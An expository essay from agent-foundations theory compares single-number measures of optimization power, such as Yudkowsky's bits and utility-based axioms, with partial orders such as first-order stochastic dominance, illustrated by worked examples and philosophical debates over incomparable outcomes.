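# Ranking how strongly a system steers outcomes: stochastic dominance, majorization and Blackwell's order

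## One number for steering, and what an ordering offers instead

A system steers when it makes some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. A thermostat steers a room's temperature, and natural selection steers a population's traits. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI-safety theory that tries to define agents and goals precisely, usually call steering "optimization" and want to measure how much of it a given system does. They usually use a single number, such as a count of bits. The alternative is a partial order, a consistent ranking that places one system above another when the comparison is clear-cut and leaves other pairs unranked. Economists, statisticians and physicists developed several such orders in the twentieth century to compare gambles, experiments and states of a gas. Nobody seems to have combined them into an account of steering.

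For example, when nobody steers a boat off a coast with eight jetties, wind and current carry it to each jetty with probability 1/8. With the autopilot on, it reaches the village jetty with probability 1/2 and the next two jetties along with probability 1/4 each. The *outcome distribution* gives the probability of each possible outcome when a given system is acting, in this case the autopilot. The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities of the same outcomes when the system is absent or takes a default action, in this case 1/8 for each jetty.

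The owner lives in the village and prefers to land near it. Listing the jetties from farthest to nearest gives a *preference ordering*, which ranks outcomes from worst to best but doesn't show how much better one is than another. A *utility function* adds that information by giving each outcome a number. Suppose the jetties are ten minutes' walk apart and the owner minds every minute equally. The negative of the walking time is then a utility function, and the differences between its values are meaningful. For example, the owner is indifferent between getting the second-nearest jetty for certain and a coin flip between the nearest and the third-nearest. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so hours would work as well as minutes.

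### Optimization power in bits

The best-known number expresses how small a target a process hit. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counted the outcomes at least as good as the one reached, divided by the number of all outcomes, and took the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. With a baseline distribution in place of a plain count, the optimization power of reaching outcome x is

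OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where P is the baseline probability. If the boat lands at the second-best of the eight jetties, two outcomes in eight are at least that good, the fraction is 1/4, and the optimization power is 2 bits. The village jetty is worth 3 bits. Each extra bit halves the target. The logarithm is there because, as Yudkowsky noted, the interesting cases are far more improbable than one in a trillion: random shuffling of letters would need a great many more tries than that to equal a Shakespeare play.

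The number depends on a state of belief. Yudkowsky described the baseline as a prior over "unoptimized" outcomes, which is hard to choose, and the number of bits as the surprise of somebody who thought no optimizer was present. On this account, a high score is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter under the essay objected to that inference. If every optimizer one might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of 10 bits is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance alone would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter proposed comparing the probability of the actual outcome, excluding all better ones, with and without an optimizer.

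The score also depends on whose preferences you use. If you flip a coin thirty times, some preference ordering ranks the resulting string first, so the string scores 30 bits under that ordering. Yudkowsky addresses this problem by using some of the evidence to infer what a mind wants and some to infer how powerful it is. The resulting model must then predict the remaining events well enough to justify the added complexity of supposing a mind. A coin that always lands heads fails this test, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description than any account of what the coin wants.

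Yudkowsky's formula scores an outcome after the fact. To score an action, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) averages the bits over the distribution of outcomes that the action produces. The autopilot reaches 3 bits half the time, 2 bits a quarter of the time and about 1.42 bits a quarter of the time, which averages to 2.35. The drifting boat averages 1.09 bits. So a system that does nothing still gets a positive score, and only the difference between a system's average and the baseline's could be credited to the system.

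### The attempt to use utilities

Bits don't measure how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky had already remarked that grading a plan, as opposed to a final outcome, might require a utility function. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that uses one, taking Shannon's information theory as their model. Shannon had turned a vague notion into a quantity with a standard unit, and perhaps someone could do the same for optimization.

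Their own candidate replaced the share of baseline probability on outcomes at least this good with the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from those outcomes. Because the zero point of utility is arbitrary, they measured utility upwards from the worst outcome. The score therefore depends on what the worst outcome is, even if it never happens. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10, reaching the best one scores 0.14 bits. Adding a fourth outcome worth −1,000, with probability zero, raises that score to 1.58 bits. They wrote that such an addition could make the score arbitrarily low, but it actually moves the score up towards Yudkowsky's original one, and the utilities matter less and less. The candidate also fails the case that motivated it. With three outcomes, the second-best always scores zero, because the only worse outcome contributes nothing to the total.

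John Wentworth showed that maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing a certain description length, which gives a measure of optimization in bits. But the difference in bits between two actions is just their difference in expected utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the measured optimization.

In August 2023 the pair tried a more systematic approach and wrote down what a good measure should satisfy. It takes a baseline distribution, an outcome distribution and a utility function, and it returns a number, subject to six formal requirements:

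1. Continuity: small changes to the inputs make only small changes to the number.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive factor changes nothing.
3. Invariance under translation: adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing.
4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: a system that leaves expected utility where the baseline had it scores zero.
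5. Strict monotonicity: of two systems, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if a system tosses a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two actions, its score is the matching weighted average of the two actions' scores.

They also informally wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird. It should lead to ideas that expected utility alone does not.

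The formal requirements nearly rule out the informal one. Any distribution is a weighted mixture of certainties, so convex-linearity makes its score a weighted average of the scores for single outcomes. Strict monotonicity makes those averages rank distributions exactly as expected utility does. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, two assignments of numbers whose averages rank all distributions alike can differ only in unit and zero point, so the outcome scores are the original utilities up to those two choices. The requirement about unchanged expected utility sets the zero point at the baseline's average. The score is therefore the gain in expected utility over the baseline, divided by a unit that scales with the utilities. For the boat, the autopilot cuts the expected walk from 35 minutes to 7.5. If the unit is the 70-minute difference between the best and worst jetties, the autopilot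 scores 27.5/70, or about 0.39.

That is a sensible number, and it is expected utility. The pair took the result as moderately strong evidence that no choice of unit would prove interesting. They did not claim a proof, since the unit may depend on the baseline and the utilities in some intricate way.

Yudkowsky's measure in bits satisfies the two invariance requirements and convex-linearity but fails the other three. The pair's counterexample to strict monotonicity has three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4, all equally likely under the baseline. One system always reaches the middle outcome. Another reaches the best outcome half the time and the worst half the time. The steady system has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but the lower average in bits, 0.58 against 0.79. Doing nothing, the baseline, gives an expected utility of 2.33 and an average of 0.72 bits, so bits rank the steady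 system below the baseline and the other system above it, the reverse of the ranking by expected utility.

That may not be a fault in the bits, because the ordering alone doesn't determine which option has the higher expected utility. If the middle utility changes from 3 to 1, the ordering stays the same, but expected utility also favors the gamble. Strict monotonicity is open to doubt too. An ordinary job may bring in more money than a successful armed robbery, but the robbery is surely harder to pull off. Someone who wants optimization power to track difficulty will not want the job to score higher, while someone who wants to count only useful steering will.

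Scott Garrabrant suggested to the pair a measure that meets the first five requirements but gives up convex-linearity. It defines disturbance, without reference to any goal, as the relative entropy between the baseline p and a distribution q. This is the sum over outcomes of p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)), which is zero when the two distributions coincide. A system's score is the *least* disturbance that would do at least as well in expected utility, so a system that causes a large disturbance for a small gain gets credit only for the small gain.

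In the three-outcome example, the smallest disturbance that raises the baseline's expected utility to the steady system's 3 changes its equal thirds to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a disturbance of 0.14 bits. For a system that lowers expected utility, Garrabrant's measure is minus the smallest disturbance that would bring expected utility back up to the baseline's level.

| System | Expected utility | Average bits (Yudkowsky) | Garrabrant's measure, bits |
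|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: each outcome 1/3 | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Always the middle outcome | 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Half worst, half best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Without convex-linearity, the score of a random mix of actions need not equal the average of their scores. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and some action raises the chance of the better one to 3/4. The action scores 0.21 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin toss gives the better outcome a chance of 5/8, which scores 0.05 bits, about half the average of 0.10. Scores therefore apply only to distributions, unlike in Shannon's theory, where individual messages carry information and entropy is the average. A system that reaches a unique best outcome with certainty has an infinite score.

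Newer work still uses single numbers, but for other purposes. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define an optimizer as a rule that takes a starting distribution, a value function and an "optimizing power" k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, expected value never falls as k rises, and in the limit the probability concentrates where value is highest. Values of k order the results of one optimizer, but they don't give a common scale for comparing different optimizers. One of their examples multiplies each outcome's probability by e^(k × value) and renormalizes, so the probability shifts gradually as k rises. Another puts all the probability on a best outcome as soon as k exceeds zero, so at k = 0.001 it already achieves a higher expected value than the gradual rule does at k = 10. The lack of a common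 scale does no harm here, because their aim is to prove what happens in the limit of heavy optimization.

### Orderings of states

Alex Altair ran into the zero-point problem in 2012, when trying to define optimization power through the rate at which expected utility changes. In a comment on MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, Altair argued that the concept should not involve utilities at all. On this view, optimization is a system's state moving up an ordering. Agents are a narrower class, and they need utilities because they choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose outcomes A, B, C, D and E run from worst to best. An agent may have to choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. Altair argued that the agent needs to know how much better E is than D to make this choice. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure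 that trains neural networks, never has to make such a choice, and neither does natural selection.

Altair was working with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory, so the question of how often an outcome occurs doesn't arise. A commenter on the same post suggested that such frequencies might be worth recording as weights, for example if a ball rolling down a hill comes to rest in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. But the commenter conceded that a utility function inferred from a system's typical behaviour is a circular standard for judging how well the system optimizes.

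The research group Dovetail also builds its definitions on orderings. Its wiki defines an optimizing system as one whose trajectory goes up a given ordering of states, so a ball rolling downhill qualifies even though no agent prefers the valley. The appeal is generality, since a theorem that assumes only an ordering assumes less about the world. But Dovetail acknowledges in *Order-theoretic optimization* that it is easier to tell whether one trajectory is going up than whether it is optimizing more strongly than another. Comparing strength would typically require more structure, "like a probability measure, or even a utility function".

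Dovetail's companion page, *Optimization*, lists the measures that each added piece of structure makes possible. An ordering alone gives two measures of strength: how far up the state has gone and for how long. (Even the first is unreliable without further structure, because splitting one intermediate state into two adds a step to the ordering.) Adding a probability measure over states lets us express these in bits and bits per unit of time. Dovetail reserves "optimization power" for the rate, whereas Yudkowsky used it for the total. If part of the system can be identified as the optimizer, one can also ask how robust it is, how easily it takes a new target, and what expected utility it achieves.

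Dovetail's remedy is to add enough structure to get a single number. One can also add the probabilities without the utilities and see which comparisons they already settle.

### Ranking only some pairs

The ordering of *outcomes* is complete, meaning that for any two jetties, the owner can tell which is nearer or that they are equally near. Dovetail found a different ranking missing, that of *systems* by their outcome distributions. This ranking may leave some pairs of systems incomparable even when every pair of outcomes can be compared.

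In a consistent ranking, every item ranks at least as high as itself, and if a ranks at least as high as b, and b as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) calls a relation with these two properties a preorder, and calls it a partial order if, in addition, no two distinct items tie. Many writers say "partial order" for both, which suits steering because two different systems may well tie. A ranking is complete if, for any two items, at least one ranks at least as high as the other. A partial order need not be complete. Two items are *incomparable* if neither ranks at least as high as the other.

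Suppose Ana has marks of 7 in mathematics and 5 in history, Ben has 6 and 4, and Carla has 4 and 9. One pupil ranks at least as high as another when none of the first pupil's marks is lower. Ana then ranks above Ben, while Carla is incomparable with both. Incomparability is different from a tie, because a pupil who tied with Ana would also rank above Ben, and Carla does not.

Suppose somebody wants a single number per pupil. The total of the marks gives 12 for Ana, 10 for Ben and 13 for Carla, while the mathematics mark alone puts Ana first and Carla last. Both numbers respect the partial order, in the sense that a pupil who ranks higher never gets the lower number. They both put Ana above Ben, but they disagree about where Carla ranks. In any partial order, numbers that respect the order cannot reverse a ranked pair, although a coarse one may give a tie. For every incomparable pair, some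 of these numbers favour one member and some the other. For example, giving 1 to everybody who ranks at least as high as Ana and 0 to everybody else puts Ana above Carla, and the same construction with Carla puts Carla above Ana. So one pupil ranks at least as high as another exactly when no number that respects the order places them lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related result by Robert Aumann from 1962: under fairly wide conditions, one can recover an incomplete preference relation from the set of all utility functions that fit it.

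Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, defines power in two layers, an ordering and then numbers. In the ordering, one situation gives at least as much power as another when it leaves open every future that the other leaves open, or equivalently when the best attainable value is at least as high for *every* utility function. A rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who is free to travel are left unranked, because each is better placed in one respect. Numbers can rank such pairs, but they require an extra input, such as a particular utility function. A theorem about the ordering holds for every number consistent with it, so there is no need to argue over which number is right. The same two-layer construction works for ranking steering by outcome distributions, although that ranking compares what systems do bring about, whereas Oberman's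 compares what people could bring about.

The extra input is easy to overlook when only the number is published. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, has catalogued about ten ways of summarizing how well an AI agent does a task, roughly half of which compare it with a human (METR, 2026). All of them use a curve showing the score reached for a given amount of money or time. In METR's typical picture, the agent scores higher at low spending and the human scores higher at high spending. Because the curves cross, the result of a comparison at a fixed budget depends on the budget chosen. Other summaries require a target score or a rate of exchange between score and money. If one curve were at least as high as the other everywhere, the choice of budget could not reverse the result.

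A partial order has no unit, so one cannot say that a system is "twice as strong" as another or average over tasks, and a regulator cannot write a threshold into a rule without first choosing a reference system. An order that requires agreement on many points may also leave almost everything unranked. For example, if two pupils' marks are independent draws from the same continuous range, the chance that one pupil does at least as well as the other in every subject is one half with two subjects and 1 in 512 with ten. How often real systems go unranked is an empirical question.

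An ordering may also leave no system that ranks at least as high as every other. In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen argued that this is less of a handicap than it seems. Sen calls an alternative optimal if it is at least as good as all the others, and maximal if no other is better. In his example, a man can prevent either the destruction of the ancient city of Nineveh or the murder of a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. The man may think as hard as anyone can and still be unable to rank the two, so a pair can be left unranked as the result of careful inquiry. He can still rank both above many worse alternatives, and he has good reason to pick one of the two and none of the rest.

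Sen calls that case assertive incompleteness and distinguishes it from tentative incompleteness, where more information or more thought might yet produce a ranking. Comparisons of steering involve both. Two systems may be unranked because each has been run only twenty times and the probabilities are still rough, in which case more runs may settle the matter. But systems may be incomparable even when the probabilities are known exactly, and then only a further assumption about how much the outcomes are worth can rank them.

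*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) argues more strongly against doing without such assumptions. It claims that when outcomes depend on chance, a preference ordering cannot compare two agents, and a real-valued function on states is needed. That is true of the pair in the post's example, but many other pairs can be compared using only an ordering of the outcomes and each agent's probabilities for them.

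## Two agents that a preference order cannot rank: first-order dominance

The example behind that claim has four states of the world. Agent 1 reaches the best state with probability 0.5 and the third best with probability 0.5. Agent 2 reaches the second best with probability 0.99 and the worst with probability 0.01.

*First-order stochastic dominance* (first-order dominance) is the standard test of whether ranking a pair like this requires a utility function. It uses only the preference ordering and the two outcome distributions.

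### The chance of doing at least this well

The chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all outcomes ranked at least as high. One distribution dominates another if this chance is at least as high for every outcome. *A Random Rule Model* (2026) defines the order this way for lotteries with finitely many prizes.

| Chance of reaching | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
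|---|---|---|
| The best state | 0.5 | 0 |
| The second best or better | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| The third best or better | 1 | 0.99 |
| The fourth or better | 1 | 1 |

Agent 1 is ahead at the top, behind at the second level and slightly ahead at the third, so neither agent dominates. As *Betting on Bets* (2026) notes, two distributions are incomparable whenever their cumulative curves cross, and these cross twice. (Majorization, which ignores the preference ordering and compares only how concentrated the probabilities are, does rank the pair, with Agent 2 on top.)

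*A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (Light, 2024) defines dominance using utilities instead. One distribution dominates another if its expected utility is at least as high for *every* increasing utility function, meaning every function that never assigns a better outcome a lower number.

The two definitions are equivalent. Write u₁, u₂, u₃ and u₄ for the utilities of the four states from best to worst, and T₁, T₂ and T₃ for the chances of reaching at least the best, second-best and third-best state. An agent is sure of at least u₄. With probability T₃ it also gains the step from u₄ to u₃, and so on up:

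expected utility = u₄ + (u₃ − u₄)T₃ + (u₂ − u₃)T₂ + (u₁ − u₂)T₁.

An increasing utility function has no negative steps, so a distribution with higher totals at every level can't have the lower expected utility. Conversely, if a distribution has the lower total at some level, some increasing utility function ranks it lower. One such function assigns 1 to every outcome at that level or better and 0 to the rest, so its expected utility equals the total at that level.

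For the two agents, the formula gives Agent 1 an advantage of

0.5(u₁ − u₂) − 0.49(u₂ − u₃) + 0.01(u₃ − u₄).

If the utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0, Agent 1 has a slightly higher expected utility than Agent 2, 2 to 1.98. If they are 10, 9, 1 and 0, Agent 2's is higher, 8.91 to 5.5. So the post is right that the preference order alone doesn't rank the two agents. But ranking them doesn't always require a full utility function. If the step from second best to best is worth at least as much as the step from third best to second best, Agent 1 ranks first.

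*Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) describes a partial order of this kind as a set of utility functions that a person thinks might represent their own preferences. First-order dominance is the case where the person rules out only the functions that contradict the preference order. Ruling out more functions can add ranked pairs but never removes any.

Changing one probability can make the two agents rankable. Suppose Agent 2 reaches the second-best state with probability 0.5 instead of 0.99, and otherwise ends in the fourth. Its totals fall to 0, 0.5 and 0.5, against Agent 1's 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Agent 1 now dominates, so no utility function that respects the ordering gives Agent 2 a higher expected utility. Agent 1 would also dominate if Agent 2 stayed at 0.99 and Agent 1 reached the best state with probability 0.99. Agent 2 cannot dominate Agent 1, however reliably it reaches the second-best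 state, because it never reaches the best one.

A small change can undo this ranking. If Agent 2's probability is 0.501 instead of 0.5, Agent 2 is ahead by 0.001 at the second level, and the pair is incomparable again. Only someone who values the step from third to second at more than 500 times the step from second to best would prefer Agent 2. Hardly anyone does, but first-order dominance ranks the pair only if even that person would agree. *Partial Stochastic Dominance* (Kamihigashi and Stachurski, 2014) describes the general problem that many distributions go unranked even when they are arbitrarily close to distributions that the order does rank. Economists have responded with several measures of "near" dominance, which again rely on a number.

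If two distributions over n outcomes are drawn at random, with every distribution equally likely, the chance that one dominates the other, so that the order can rank them, is exactly 2/n. That is one half for four outcomes and one fifth for ten. The differences between the two distributions, taken outcome by outcome, add up to zero. If these differences are arranged in a circle from the best outcome to the worst, then, barring ties, exactly one starting point keeps every running total positive until the circle closes. One distribution dominates the other when that starting point is the best outcome. Each of the n outcomes is equally likely to be the starting point, so each distribution has a 1/n chance of dominating the other. Real systems aren't random draws, so when two systems pursue the same goal, one may dominate the other more or less often than this.

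### The baseline as a hidden utility function

Average optimization power in bits also uses an ordering, but it can rank every pair of agents because it adds a baseline distribution. If all four states are equally likely without an agent, Agent 1 ranks first. A different baseline can reverse the ranking, even though the agents' behavior is unchanged.

| Baseline, best to worst | Bits for each state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
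|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2, 1, 0.42, 0 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 0.10, 0.01, 0.80, 0.09 | 3.32, 3.18, 0.14, 0 | 1.73 | 3.15 |
| 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.00 | 1.98 |

Under the second baseline, chance reaches the best state 10% of the time and the second best or better 11% of the time, so the two are almost equally hard to match. Chance reaches the third best or better 91% of the time, so reaching the third best state scores almost nothing. Agent 2 consistently reaches the second best state, so it scores very well.

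The last row has the same scores as the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 did above, and this is no accident. Choosing a baseline for bits amounts to choosing a utility function. This leads to a result that nobody seems to have published, although the proof is short: *on a finite set of outcomes, one distribution first-order dominates another exactly when its average bits are at least as high under every baseline that gives each outcome a positive probability.*

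Suppose first that one distribution dominates the other. Under such a baseline, the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome shrinks with each step up the ordering, so better outcomes get more bits. Bits are therefore an increasing utility function, and the dominating distribution has at least as high an average number of bits.

For the other direction, take any utility function u that is 0 for the worst outcome and rises at every step. Build a baseline in which the chance of doing at least as well as outcome x is 2^(−u(x)). This chance is 1 at the worst outcome, falls at every step up and never reaches 0, so the differences between neighbouring levels are positive probabilities that add up to 1. Under this baseline the bits for x are exactly u(x). If one distribution has at least as high an average in bits under every baseline, it therefore has at least as high an expected utility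 for every strictly increasing function. Functions with flat stretches, such as the one with only the values 0 and 1, are limits of strictly increasing ones, so the inequality holds for them too. (Outcomes that tie in the ordering count as one outcome here.)

We can often fix the baseline by running the environment without the agent and recording what happens, and then only one row of the table applies. But even a fixed baseline doesn't settle the ranking, because measuring in bits also means choosing the logarithm, and another function could rank the agents differently.

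Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1995), in *Expected Utility without Utility*, come closest to the result about baselines, but use a different score. They rescale a bounded increasing utility function to run from 0 to 1 and treat it as the cumulative distribution of a random benchmark. The expected utility of a lottery is then the probability that it does at least as well as an independent draw from the benchmark. One lottery first-order dominates another when this probability is at least as high for the first as for the second, for every benchmark.

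They suggest several interpretations of the benchmark, none of which they find completely convincing. One is what would happen if the person opted out of the decision, which is close to a baseline in the steering sense. If the benchmark is the second baseline in the table, 0.10, 0.01, 0.80 and 0.09, Agent 1 does at least as well as an independent draw from it with probability 0.945, and Agent 2 with probability 0.892. Measured in bits, with the same baseline and ordering of states, Agent 2 is far ahead. The logarithm gives high scores for reaching states that chance rarely matches, whereas the benchmark score is high when an agent usually does no worse than chance. The third-best state is no worse than 89% of the draws, so Agent 1 loses little by landing there. The two scores can disagree about this pair only because neither agent dominates.

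We can also compare both agents with the baseline. With four equally likely states, doing nothing gives totals of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Agent 1 dominates this baseline, so it is at least as good as no agent under every utility function that respects the ordering. Agent 2 does not, because it never reaches the best state, which occurs a quarter of the time without an agent. Someone who cares only about the best state would rather switch Agent 2 off. Average bits don't reveal this loss, since Agent 2 scores 0.99 and the baseline 0.85.

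### Altair's five states

In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, Altair used a similar pair to argue that agents need utilities. One has a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other has a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E, the best state. Altair called a numerical measure of the states' values "the only way" to decide.

The first gamble has a 70% chance of reaching at least D, against 60% for the second, and it is also more likely to reach at least C and at least B. But only the second gamble can reach E. The curves cross, so Altair is right that the ordering leaves the choice open. If the five states are equally spaced, both gambles average 2.4 steps above A. If the step from D to E is worth any more than the others, the second gamble has the higher average.

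If D replaces E in the second gamble, the first gamble dominates. An agent could then choose correctly knowing only the ordering and the probabilities. An agent needs a utility function when no available option dominates the rest, not whenever outcomes are uncertain, as Altair's argument suggests.

One reply to Altair was that an agent has to choose an action but doesn't have to rank the gambles. It could average the two distributions and sample from the result, which amounts to tossing a coin between the gambles. This lets the agent act, but it doesn't establish which gamble is better. Each total for the mixture is the average of the two original totals, so the mixture is incomparable with both gambles.

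Other rules rank crossing pairs using only an ordering. *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) gives axioms for a person who judges each action by one quantile of its outcomes, such as the median. The median outcome is D for Altair's first gamble and E for the second, so a median maximizer takes the second. At the 35th percentile from the bottom, the first gamble gives D and the second gives A, so someone who judges by that quantile takes the first. "The only way" was therefore too strong, but a quantile rule still needs an extra input, the choice of quantile, which reflects how cautious the person is.

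Agent 2 does better at the 25th percentile, but Agent 1 does better at the 60th. Agent 1 also does better at the extreme bottom because it never lands in the fourth state. A single quantile also ignores most of the distribution. For example, a 51% chance of E with a 49% chance of A has the same median as E for certain, even though E for certain dominates.

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, argues that dominance might be enough as a general theory of choice. On this view, its failure to rank some options is less of a problem than it seems, because the value of the world also depends on a great deal that the chooser doesn't control. If that background is uncertain enough, adding it to the payoffs of two options can uncross their curves, and dominance then recovers most of the plausible verdicts of expected value. It also avoids some awkward ones, such as that one should give up a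 great deal for a minute chance of an astronomical prize. But adding a background to a payoff only makes sense if outcomes have meaningful sizes, so this doesn't help an agent that can only rank outcomes from A to E.

### Outcomes that are only partly ordered

So far, any two outcomes have had a definite order. But many goals have several parts that nobody has weighed against each other, and the level-by-level definition fails for these goals. Russell shows this in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* with a writer, Inga, who wants good coffee and a pleasant atmosphere. Either is better than neither, and both are better than either alone, but coffee alone and atmosphere alone are incomparable.

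The first café, the Percolator, offers both the coffee and the atmosphere when it is open, but it is closed a third of the time, and then Inga gets neither. The second, Quixote's, offers both a third of the time, only the coffee a third of the time and only the atmosphere a third of the time. The Percolator is more likely to provide both, with a probability of 2/3 against 1/3. The chance of an outcome at least as good as coffee alone is 2/3 at each café, and the same is true for atmosphere alone. So for any given outcome, the Percolator is at least as likely as Quixote's to provide something at least as good. Yet Inga never gets neither at Quixote's, so it is the better choice if getting neither is bad enough.

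The definition fails because it checks only the chance of doing at least as well as a single outcome, and getting *at least one* of the two goods doesn't correspond to any single outcome. Russell's first repair uses upper sets, which are sets of outcomes that contain, along with any member, every outcome at least as good. One distribution dominates another if it gives at least as high a probability to every upper set. The set containing coffee alone, atmosphere alone and both has probability 2/3 at the Percolator and 1 at Quixote's, so the cafés are incomparable. If the ordering of a finite set of outcomes is complete, the upper sets are the levels used before, so the two definitions agree.

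Russell prefers to define dominance by pairing. One distribution dominates another if their outcomes can be paired, with equal probability on each side of a pair, so that the first distribution's outcome is never worse than the second's. Suppose one gamble wins a scooter if a card is red and another wins it if the card is a club. The red-card gamble dominates the club gamble, even though the club gamble sometimes wins when the red-card gamble doesn't. A gamble that wins on diamonds has the same odds as the club gamble, and the red-card gamble wins whenever the diamond gamble does, so it dominates both. At the cafés, no such pairing favors the Percolator, because no outcome at Quixote's is as bad as finding the Percolator closed.

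For finite or countable sets of outcomes, the upper-set and pairing definitions agree. *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) lists both, along with the definition by increasing functions, as equivalent on a broad class of partially ordered spaces. The upper-set and pairing definitions can disagree when outcomes vary continuously. In another of Russell's examples, a person cares infinitely more about love than money, and the amount of love is uniformly random. Picking up a $100 bill is plainly better than leaving it, and the pairing definition ranks it higher, but the upper-set definition ranks the two options equally because the probability of every upper set is the same.

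Statisticians use the definition that Russell calls naive, but under another name. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), there are two standard extensions of dominance to several dimensions. The more common one uses all upper sets, and the other uses only upper orthants, the sets defined by a minimum on each dimension. The upper-orthant version ranks the Percolator first in the café example.

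That ranking makes sense if the goods complement each other. Suppose neither good is worth 0 and one alone is worth 1. If both together are worth 3, the Percolator averages 2 and Quixote's averages 1.67. If both together are worth only 1.5, the averages are 1 and 1.17. The Percolator is at least as good whenever the two goods together are worth at least the sum of their separate values. Choosing between these orders for a system with a two-part goal therefore requires deciding how much achieving one part is worth compared with achieving both.

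### Should dominance guide a choice between incomparable things?

Some philosophers accept these definitions but doubt that a rational person must follow them when outcomes are incomparable. The standard test case is opaque sweetening, which Caspar Hare described in 2010. A person has no preference between A and B, and a small bonus on either doesn't create one. They prefer A+ to A and B+ to B, but have no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A. A fair coin then decides the payoffs of two gambles:

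| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The sweetened gamble dominates the plain one because A+ can be paired with A and B+ with B. Yet however the coin lands, the person doesn't prefer the sweetened gamble's outcome to the plain one's. In 2014, Miriam Schoenfield and, separately, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argued that the person may have no preference between the gambles. Ralf Bader defended dominance in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), and Francis and Gustafsson did so in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025).

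One argument for the permission appeals to deference to one's better-informed self. The person knows that with full information they wouldn't prefer the sweetened gamble, so they need not prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler coin toss. One gamble gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives the reverse. The person knows that with full information they would prefer one of the two, but any attitude other than indifference would be absurd before the toss. So one can't always adopt the attitudes of one's better-informed self.

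A second argument is that only final outcomes matter, so a coin result that leads to no preferred outcome should count for nothing. Francis and Gustafsson object that this rule produces a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three gambles. The first gamble gives A+, B and A in those states, the second gives A, A+ and B, and the third gives B, A and A+. The first beats the second because it gives A+ instead of A in one state, and the other two states count for nothing because neither outcome is preferred. Likewise, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first.

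Their own case for dominance rests on the reasons behind the preferences. Let A be a career as a lawyer and B a career as a poet, with a dollar of extra salary as the bonus. Poetry is more fulfilling and law pays better, but both gambles offer the same chance of each career, so the only difference between them is the extra dollar.

They also give a direct argument. Suppose someone doesn't care which side of a coin brings an apple and which brings poison, and likewise for an orange and poison. With three equally likely states, we can swap these outcomes two at a time, each time ignoring the state that doesn't change. Three swaps exchange the apple and the orange. If preferences are transitive, the person must also be indifferent about which side of the coin brings the apple and which the orange. The sweetened gamble is better in every state than the plain gamble with its sides reversed, so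 it is also better than the plain gamble.

A critic can object that the starting assumption is nearly the same as dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the assumption covers only pairs in which one outcome is at least as good in every respect, and that rejecting it would mean giving up almost all reasoning from probabilities. Their reply seems right, although it won't persuade someone who denies that states with identical outcomes can be ignored.

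The dispute matters less for measuring steering than for choosing between options, because an outcome distribution doesn't show which result of one system goes with which result of another. To apply the rival principle, one would need to run both systems under matched conditions and record their results in pairs.

A related dispute concerns orders that rank more pairs than dominance does. Negative Dominance is the principle that one gamble can be better than another only if some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. Francis and Gustafsson reject this principle, using a choice between two job offers as a counterexample. One offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and days in proportion to their amounts will prefer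 the first offer to the coin toss, even if they don't prefer it to either of the toss's two outcomes.

Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with the standard axiom of Independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. Under Independence, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, never changes which is preferred. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up Independence.

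Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, attribute the problem to incomparability itself. They show that, given some plausible background assumptions, incomparability makes a weak form of Negative Dominance conflict with the principle that a lottery is better if it improves some people's prospects and leaves everyone else's equally good.

First-order dominance alone never violates Negative Dominance, because if one distribution strictly dominates another, the pairing must match at least one outcome of the first with a worse outcome of the second. First-order dominance also leaves the job offer unranked, because only the coin toss can pay $200,000. Ranking the plain package first requires a further assumption about how money and days add up.

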